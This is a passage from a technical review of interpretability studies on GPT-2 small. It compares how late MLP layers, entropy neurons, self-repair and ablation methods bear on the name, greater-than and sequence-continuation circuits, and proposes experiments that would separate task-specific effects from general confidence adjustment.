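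| 7.11 | MLP 7, on number sequences | 42–45% |
| 6.1 | MLP 7, on number sequences | 4–10% |

The other three heads in the greater-than circuit (5.1, 5.5 and 6.9) are in none of the sequence circuits. Hanna and colleagues had to add heads 7.11 and 6.1 when they replaced the sentence about a war with a list of years. Lan and colleagues independently found both heads using sequences inside sentences. These two heads therefore seem to respond to sequences, while head 9.1 matters for both kinds of prompt.

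Both tasks also depend on MLP 9, but each could use a different few hundred of the layer's 3,072 neurons. One could check this by ranking the neurons on each task and comparing the lists.

The effect of removing the shared parts together is mostly unknown. In GPT-2 small, Lan and colleagues removed heads and MLPs one at a time and measured the effect on the sequence tasks but not on greater-than. They also ran each circuit on the other sequence tasks. The numerals circuit gets 48% of the full model's score on number words and 114% on months, so the tasks use overlapping but not identical parts.

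The name circuit, with its 26 heads and all twelve MLPs, scored between −7% and −16% on the same tasks. The late MLPs can't continue a sequence unless the right heads supply their input.

The large joint ablations were done on Llama-2-7B, a much bigger model. Setting the 80 to 90 heads of a sequence circuit to zero made the model fail on at least 96% of number sequences and 92% of two-digit sums and subtractions. Removing 100 random heads caused failures on 3–28% of the sequences and 20–33% of the arithmetic problems. These experiments removed only heads, so they don't test the role of late MLPs even in that model.

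Gould, Ho and colleagues found in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small* that just two heads can account for most of the model's ability to complete "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday", and that this extends to months and numbers. This need not conflict with the large effect of MLP 9. If the MLPs kept running while the other heads were ablated, the result would describe two heads plus the MLPs, as it does in the name task.

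### From a head to a next-token neuron

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) traced links from heads to particular late neurons, which none of these circuit studies did. It started from next-token neurons, whose effect is easy to read. Each has an output vector that closely matches the vector of a single token, so it raises that token's logit when it fires.

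For GPT-2 small, they selected the top 20 such neurons from the last three layers. They ran 10,000 texts through the model and kept the 20 that most activated each neuron. For each of these texts, they multiplied every head's output by the neuron's input weights. Apart from layer norm, this gives the head's contribution to the sum that determines whether the neuron fires. This calculation is still missing for the MLP 10 neurons in the year task.

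They then looked for heads that contributed strongly on some of these texts and weakly on others. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, described the difference and used its description to predict whether the head would be active on new texts. For GPT-2 small, these predictions were better than a random baseline. Four examples from the model are:

| Neuron | Token it predicts | Context in which the head activates it | Head |
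|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 in MLP 10 | "so" | "a week or so" | 0.11 |
| 1453 in MLP 10 | "then" | if-statements in shell scripts | 9.1 |
| 822 in MLP 11 | "time" | "this time" | 9.7 |
| 3015 in MLP 11 | "on" | "and so on" | 0.10 |

The study numbers all the heads in one list, and the last column is based on the assumption that the list runs layer by layer from zero. If that is right, the head that brings the start year to MLP 9 also helps a neuron in MLP 10 predict "then" in computer code, so its role is evidently not limited to numbers.

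Neo and colleagues checked the links by setting individual heads to zero. In GPT-2 small, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on texts where the head had been active than on texts where it hadn't ($p \approx 10^{-5}$). The changes were small, which they attribute to possible backup heads or to other heads active in the same contexts. Zeroing a head also removes everything else it does, so the token's probability could fall for reasons that don't involve the neuron. Patching only the connection from the head to the neuron would be a cleaner test.

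Most of the detailed examples come from GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. There, one head activates a neuron for "as" after phrases like "as early" but not after "such". Another neuron, for "number", is activated by one head for rankings ("number one") and by another for identification numbers ("passport number"). This division among heads may also exist in GPT-2 small, but the four published examples from that model show only one head per neuron.

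### Copied answers and new ones

| Behaviour | Were MLPs candidates? | Treatment of MLPs | Result for MLPs 8 to 11 | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | No | Left running; mean-ablated in an appendix | Little effect singly; not tested as a group | Not tested |
| Greater-than | Yes | Patched along chosen paths | All four kept; direct drops of 14%, 28% and 56% for MLPs 8, 9 and 10 | MLP 10 in detail |
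| Acronyms | Yes | Patched; unclear in the final test | None kept; no figures | Not tested |
| Sequence continuation | Yes | Mean-ablated during pruning | MLP 9 in the shared circuit; single drops of 71–84% for MLP 9 and 20–43% for the others | Not tested |
| Copy suppression by head 10.7 | No | Indirect routes from the head ablated together | Not tested separately | Not tested |

The table leaves out the gendered pronoun task, in which the model predicts a pronoun from the subject of a rhetorical question. Researchers outlined a preliminary circuit for this task in 2023. They partly used ACDC, whose usual graph includes the MLPs, so these layers were probably candidates for the circuit, but a preliminary outline is weak evidence for this comparison.

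On its face, the table supports the idea that copying needs the late MLPs less. The best evidence comes from comparing the name task with sequence continuation. For both, researchers replaced one MLP at a time with its average output over related prompts, left the rest of the model intact and measured a logit difference. Removing a single late MLP had little effect in the name task, but removing MLP 9 reduced the logit difference by at least 71% in each sequence task. The acronym study also tested the MLPs and supports the same conclusion, but it didn't publish the numbers.

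The choice of tests still explains part of the pattern. The copy-suppression study focused on one head, and the name study excluded the MLPs from its circuit before testing them. No one has reported removing MLPs 8 to 11 as a group in either copying task, so they could still be necessary together. Neo and colleagues had the opposite bias. They started from late neurons, so they were bound to find late neurons that predict new words.

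The distinction between copying a token and producing a new one is also not entirely clear. In the acronym task, the letter movers turn a "C" that follows a space into a "C" that doesn't, which is a different token. Head 9.1 turns 78 into 79. A head can do this because its weights can hold a fixed mapping from the token it reads to different tokens that it promotes. Producing a new token therefore doesn't require an MLP in principle, even if GPT-2 small relies on one for sequences.

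The experiments support a narrower claim, that single late MLPs matter a great deal in two families of numerical or ordered tasks. No one has shown that a single late MLP matters much for copying names or letters. The comparison would be fair if researchers ablated MLPs 8 to 11 together on all of these tasks, replacing each MLP's output with its average over prompts that call for the same kind of answer.

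It would help to include a task that has no ordered sequence and whose answer isn't in the prompt, such as the one in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025), where the model has to continue "Alice" with "walks" but "Alice and Bob" with "walk". If removing the late MLPs hurt verb conjugation no more than it hurt copying a name, the important difference would probably be whether the task involves ordered quantities rather than whether the answer is in the prompt.

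## Separating work on the task from general work on the output

The drops of 20% to 84% in the sequence tasks, like the greater-than percentages, measure how much a score changes when researchers alter an MLP. A change in score doesn't prove that the MLP works on the task. The late MLPs run at every token, and some of what they do is useful in almost any text, such as making the model less confident or adjusting the logits of common words. This general work also changes the scores on names and years.

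### Changing a score without favouring an answer

Suppose the final layer norm's divisor, the standard deviation of the residual stream, is 10. A neuron adds a large vector in a direction that has no effect on the logits, which raises the divisor to 12. This divides every logit by 1.2, except for a constant part that layer norm adds afterwards. On the name task, the average logit difference would fall from 3.56 to 2.97, and the odds of "Mary" over "John" from 35:1 to about 19:1. The neuron can do this without any information about either name.

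The same neuron would also lower the score on the year task. Suppose there are 50 valid years and 50 wrong ones, and each valid year's logit is 2.3 higher than each wrong year's. The probability difference is then 82%, and the same shrinkage lowers it to 74%. This 8-point drop is more than half the drop from patching MLP 8's direct path, even though the neuron treats all years alike.

A neuron could also raise every token's logit in proportion to how common the token is. If "John" is more common than "Mary", this favors "John" whether or not it is the right answer. With random names the effect averages out, because each name is the right answer about as often as the wrong one. It doesn't average out in the year task, because late years are valid more often than early ones. If high two-digit numbers were more common in text, raising common numbers would improve the score even if the neuron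 didn't compare years.

### Checks that tell the cases apart

Shrinking all the logits changes the correct answer's probability but leaves the tokens in almost the same order, so a change in the answer's rank usually means a layer did more than change the model's confidence. In the sequence tasks, the top token switches to the next number at MLP 9 on nearly every numeral prompt, which a change in confidence can't explain.

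An unchanged rank is less informative. If an MLP working on the task supplies 1 point of a 3.56-point lead, removing it still leaves the right name ahead. Comparing other pairs of tokens helps. If an ablation reduces both the gap between the two names and the gap between "the" and "a" by a sixth, the likely cause is a change in confidence. Removing MLP 11 reduced the logit difference in the sequence tasks by 20–25%, but nobody has reported whether other gaps shrank by as much.

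A researcher can also ablate the component while holding the final layer norm's divisor at its original value. This removes any part of the effect that came from rescaling.

Control prompts should call for the same kind of answer without requiring the task. "The war began in the year 17" calls for a two-digit number but gives no start year to exceed. If MLP 10 raises the logits of late years just as much on this prompt, that part of its output doesn't come from comparing years. Unrelated text makes a poor control because a neuron that responds to dates in general would look specific to the year task.

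Mean ablation over good control prompts preserves general work that is the same on all of them. But confidence varies between prompts, so mean ablation doesn't fully preserve an MLP's adjustment to confidence. Averaging also cancels the differences between outputs, so the mean vector is usually shorter than a typical output. Replacing the MLP's output with the mean can therefore shrink the residual stream and make the model more confident, even if the MLP contributed nothing to the task. Holding the layer norm's divisor fixed guards against this too.

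### Late neurons that raise or lower groups of tokens

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in models trained from different random seeds. They used five small and five medium models from a replication of GPT-2. The small ones have the same architecture as OpenAI's GPT-2 small but different weights, so neuron numbers don't correspond between them and OpenAI's model. Over 100 million tokens, about 4% of neurons in the small model they examined, and about 1% in the medium model, had close counterparts in the other four of the same size.

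Almost all of the shared neurons in the medium model's later layers have an easily described effect on the output logits. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a group of related tokens, such as whole numbers from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a group, and partition neurons raise the logits of one part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest. One partition neuron favours tokens that begin with a space over those that don't.

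In all five medium models, prediction neurons become more common after the middle layers, and suppression neurons become much more common at the very end. Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token actually belongs to the group they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that combining several of them with prediction neurons gives a better-calibrated estimate than any one neuron alone.

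In the heatmaps of MLP 10, the tenth-ranked neuron lowers all two-digit years when the start year is late. It could be a suppression neuron of this general kind, though the published examples involve four-digit numbers in another model. Such a neuron could rank highly in a patching experiment just because the model predicts a year less confidently on some prompts than on others.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), ablated shared neurons in five models trained from scratch and found that this significantly raised the loss. These neurons therefore matter for predicting ordinary text, but that doesn't determine how much they contribute to any one task.

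### Neurons that regulate confidence

Gurnee and colleagues found a final-layer neuron in the medium model whose weights were among the largest in the model, but whose direct effect on the logits was the most uniform of any neuron. Training penalised large weights, so the neuron was presumably useful. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the layer norm's divisor rose sharply and predictions became more spread out, while the rank of the true next token mostly stayed the same. They called neurons like this entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out a prediction is.

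Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-2 small in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They used singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to split the 768-dimensional residual stream into separate directions and measure how strongly each affects the logits. Roughly the last dozen directions have almost no effect, so a vector written there increases the stream's norm but barely changes any logit except through layer norm. They studied six neurons in MLP 11 that write almost entirely to these directions, and name five in the text: 584, 2123, 2378, 2870 and 2910.

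They tested the mechanism by replacing one neuron's activation at a time with its mean over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss twice, first letting the final layer norm recompute and then holding its divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed about 80% of the effect for the entropy neurons in GPT-2 small. The logit lens would miss most of what these neurons do, because it measures only what they add directly to the logits.

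Neuron 2378 has the strongest effect. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the mean, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model already predicted well and rose on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. The neuron thus slightly raises the loss on most predictions but prevents large errors on a few.

Confidence is especially high when text repeats, because the model can continue by copying. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and recorded the neurons during the second copy. The activations of neurons 584, 2123, 2378 and 2910 changed substantially. Capping neuron 2378 at its average from the first copy lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, while capping 584 or 2123 raised it slightly. In naturally occurring text with six-token repeats, capping 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Neuron 2870 fires strongly only at the start of a repetition,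 when copying is more likely to be a mistake.

These neurons respond to heads that also belong to the task circuits. Stolfo and colleagues forced heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9 to attend only to the first token, which effectively turns them off. Turning off 5.1 alone lowered neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4, and turning off all three brought it close to its level before the repetition. Replacing 5.1's output with its average during repeated text lowered the activation only to about 8. The neuron therefore responds mainly to a signal that text is repeating, regardless of which words repeat.

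All three heads are in the greater-than circuit, and 5.5 and 6.9 are also in the name circuit. The heads may affect the neurons through the other late MLPs. For five of the six neurons, head 11.8 and MLPs 8 to 10 contribute strongly to the change in activation, while the three heads' direct contributions often have the wrong sign. Stolfo and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. If the finding holds on the year task, part of what MLPs 8 to 10 send to MLP 11 may concern confidence rather than the comparison.

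A circuit test can preserve or remove general work on the output, depending on which activations it substitutes. The original year prompt and its 01 counterpart both repeat the words "the year 17", so patching with 01-inputs should keep most of any response to the repetition. The name study's reference prompts contain three different names, so no name repeats. Replacing MLP 11's output with its average over those prompts could remove a response to the repeated "John" along with any work on choosing "Mary".

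Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. GPT-2 small has some in MLP 11, but they affect the output less than the entropy neurons do. The details come mostly from Pythia 410M, another language model, in which one such neuron suppresses common tokens. That model favours common tokens too much on average, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the overall token frequencies.

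### Making up for a removed head

An MLP can also change a task's score in a general way, by partly cancelling an earlier component's output. If that component is ablated, the MLP's response looks like compensation, even if the MLP would partly cancel any strong prediction. Researchers call the resulting recovery in the score self-repair. The backup name mover heads are the best-known example in GPT-2 small, but MLPs and layer norm can produce the same effect.

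Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect of removing a single attention head. If the head's output made the residual stream vector longer, removing it makes layer norm divide by a smaller number, which scales up everything else in the stream, including other contributions to the same answer. On the 2% of tokens from a large text collection where each head mattered most, they found that layer norm has a significant effect for heads in later layers.

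A few neurons in an MLP can also cause self-repair, through a mechanism Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. It works like the earlier example in which an MLP subtracted 0.4 from a head's 1 point. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the MLP appears to repair 0.4 points of damage when it has only stopped cancelling the head's signal.

Suppression neurons are natural candidates for this role. If a neuron fires when a name is a likely next token and lowers the logits of names, it will fire less when a name mover head is missing. This weaker firing would change the name task's logit difference only if the neuron lowered one name's logit more than the other's, apart from any effect on the layer norm's divisor.

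Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation, but a paper published two years later argued that it has one.

### Adjusting the name movers by degrees

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components already oppose another part's signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal removes this opposition rather than making the components switch on. A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that the later component's contribution will change. Ablating the signal by intermediate amounts can distinguish them, because the contribution of a component that switches on should stay constant up to some point, while that of a component that responds in proportion should change linearly.

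On GPT-2 small's name task, they used pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. They set the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 to mixtures of their values on the two prompts. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the heads unchanged, 0 puts them halfway, and −1 gives them their values from the other prompt. At each dose they measured how much a later component $r$ contributes to the logit difference, by replacing its output with its value on the partner prompt under the mirrored dose. Their proposed law for this contribution is

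$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution at dose 0 and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. A negative slope means that the component opposes the name movers' signal.

Ten heads from the published circuit are in layers 10 and 11, where they can respond to 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, has the steepest slope, at −0.886. Changing the name movers from their original values to those of the other prompt therefore raises its contribution by about 1.8 points. The next steepest is −0.127, for backup name mover 11.2. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. Head 11.10's response followed a curve, but it became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled 10.7, which suggests that 11.10 had been responding to the name movers largely through 10.7.

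The result supports a standing opposition in head 10.7 more strongly than a law for the whole circuit. The lines are fitted to three doses, and the two held-out doses lie between them, so another smooth curve could fit as well. Without the point for the intact model, two of the seven heads no longer meet the criterion, and head 8.10 begins to meet it even though it runs before the name movers and can't respond to them. Ahmad and colleagues report these problems.

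The paper measures no MLPs in GPT-2 small. The contributions are total effects, so the slope for head 10.7 can include effects that pass through MLPs 10 and 11. The paper does measure MLP neurons in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on a task of judging statements true or false. Of 54 neurons that could respond to the adjusted components, 49 followed the law, with 35 opposing the signal and 14 reinforcing it. The researchers selected neurons whose output vectors promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so these proportions don't describe MLP neurons in general.

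In those larger models, rescaling by the final norm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This conflicts with Rushing and Nanda less than it may seem to, because replacing an output with the one from a matching prompt can leave the residual stream about as long as before, whereas deleting the output tends to shorten it.

The same procedure would work on the late MLPs. One could adjust heads 9.6 and 9.9 and measure the contributions of MLPs 9, 10 and 11. MLP 8 would serve as a control, because it runs before both heads. A negative slope for MLP 10 would mean that it opposes the name movers in the intact model, and that the name study's path patching understated what these heads write.

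### Seven consensus neurons and one exception neuron in MLP 11

For *Darkness Visible*, Peter Balogh recorded the activations of MLP 11's neurons on 512,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles and sorted the neurons by when they fire. Seven "consensus" neurons each fire on 79–91% of tokens, and he assigns each a linguistic property, such as continuing a clause or referring to something concrete. The "exception" neuron, 2123, fires strongly on 11.3% of tokens, and does so much less often when more of the consensus neurons fire.

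Neuron 2123 belongs to a group of 20 that Balogh sorts into three tiers. Five core neurons push the prediction toward words such as "the" and "and". Ten others suppress wrong candidates, and five detect boundaries such as the start of a paragraph. He interprets these 20 and the seven consensus neurons, 27 in total, as a routing mechanism. He takes the other neurons, about 3,040 opaque ones, to hold distributed knowledge.

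His main evidence that the consensus neurons matter is a comparison of the next token's probability with and without the layer's output:

| Consensus neurons firing | Tokens | Average change in the next token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 206 | +0.187 |
| 2 of 7 | 3,051 | +0.045 |
| 4 of 7 | 12,617 | +0.014 |
| 5 of 7 | 34,155 | −0.004 |
| 7 of 7 | 77,950 | −0.020 |

At least five of the seven neurons fire on about 89% of tokens, and on those tokens the layer lowers the correct token's probability on average. Balogh calls the layer's intervention counterproductive here and suggests that skipping the layer on the most predictable tokens could save computation.

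Comparing rank with probability suggests instead that the layer improves the model's top choice while also hedging. When all seven consensus neurons fire, the layer moves the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, but the token's average probability falls. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Lowering a probability from 0.90 to 0.86 raises the loss by 0.05, while raising one from 0.001 to 0.005 reduces it by 1.6. A layer can therefore lower the average probability and still reduce the average loss.

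Balogh calls the account "diagnostic, not causal". Zeroing neuron 2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, so the neuron indicates which pattern is active but doesn't control it. Zeroing all 20 neurons in the exception group raises perplexity by 2.1%. The five core neurons account for 54% of the output vector's length on tokens where the exception neuron fires strongly, but removing them raises perplexity by only 0.2%.

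Four of the five entropy neurons named by Stolfo and colleagues are among Balogh's 27, although his paper doesn't cite their study:

| Neuron in MLP 11 | Stolfo and colleagues | *Darkness Visible* |
|---|---|---|
| 2123 | Activation changes on repeated text; capping it slightly raises entropy | Exception neuron, in the core |
| 2910 | Activation changes on repeated text | Core |
| 584 | Activation changes on repeated text; capping it slightly raises entropy | Suppresses wrong candidates |
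| 2378 | Hedges; capping it strongly lowers entropy on repeated text | Suppresses wrong candidates |
| 2870 | Fires at the start of a repetition | Not among the 27 |

The overlap is independent evidence that these neurons are unusual, but it also challenges Balogh's description of them. He infers from the neurons' output vectors that the core promotes words like "the". But the output vectors of entropy neurons lie almost entirely in directions that hardly affect the logits, and one can always rank tokens by the remaining effects, however tiny. Output in these directions would also help explain why removing the core has so little effect, even though it can supply over half of the output's length.

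The evidence that no earlier layer has a structure comparable to the one in MLP 11 is limited. Balogh measured how often pairs of neurons fire together, on a scale from 0 for never to 1 for always. The core of MLP 11 scored 0.998. His automatic survey, which selects the neurons itself, found a maximum of 0.384 in MLP 10 and lower values in the layers before it. But it found only 0.123 in MLP 11, so it missed the known structure there and could also have missed a similar one in MLP 8, 9 or 10.

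An untrained copy of the model showed no such structure, so training must have produced it. Balogh recovered the same seven consensus neurons when he applied the earlier criteria to the larger dataset, but he was checking his own result on the same model. He lists the use of one model and one kind of text as limitations.

One of his experiments shows how general neurons can mislead task studies. He ranked MLP 11's neurons by their estimated influence on each of 20 factual prompts, using a method that others had used to find neurons that store facts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a prompt were among his 27 general neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the 27 each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, though the facts were unrelated. Someone who studied only a prompt about the capital of France might have concluded that these neurons store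 "Paris".

### General neurons in the task circuits

Neither Stolfo and colleagues nor Balogh tested the neurons they studied in the name, greater-than, acronym or sequence circuits. The tests on repeated text come closest, because they connect neurons in MLP 11 to heads that two of these circuits use. Haider and colleagues kept 420 neurons of MLP 11 for the greater-than task. These may include some of the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues or Balogh studied, but Haider and colleagues' method could also omit an entropy neuron that fires equally on the original and 01 prompts.

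General effects can't account for the whole greater-than result. MLPs 9 and 10 write patterns with a boundary that moves with the start year, which neither a uniform change in confidence nor a fixed preference for common numbers could produce. MLP 11 promotes roughly the 50 years after the start year, so some of its output is also specific to the task. But it contains all the entropy neurons described here, so its effect on the score may combine task-specific and general work.

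A researcher could separate work on the task from general work on the output by fixing the five named entropy neurons at their average activations on each task, once letting the layer norm's divisor change and once holding it constant. If the logit difference or probability difference changed only in the first run, these neurons would be affecting the score by adjusting confidence. Repeating both runs with the rest of MLP 11 ablated instead would show how much of the layer's effect comes from work on the answer itself.
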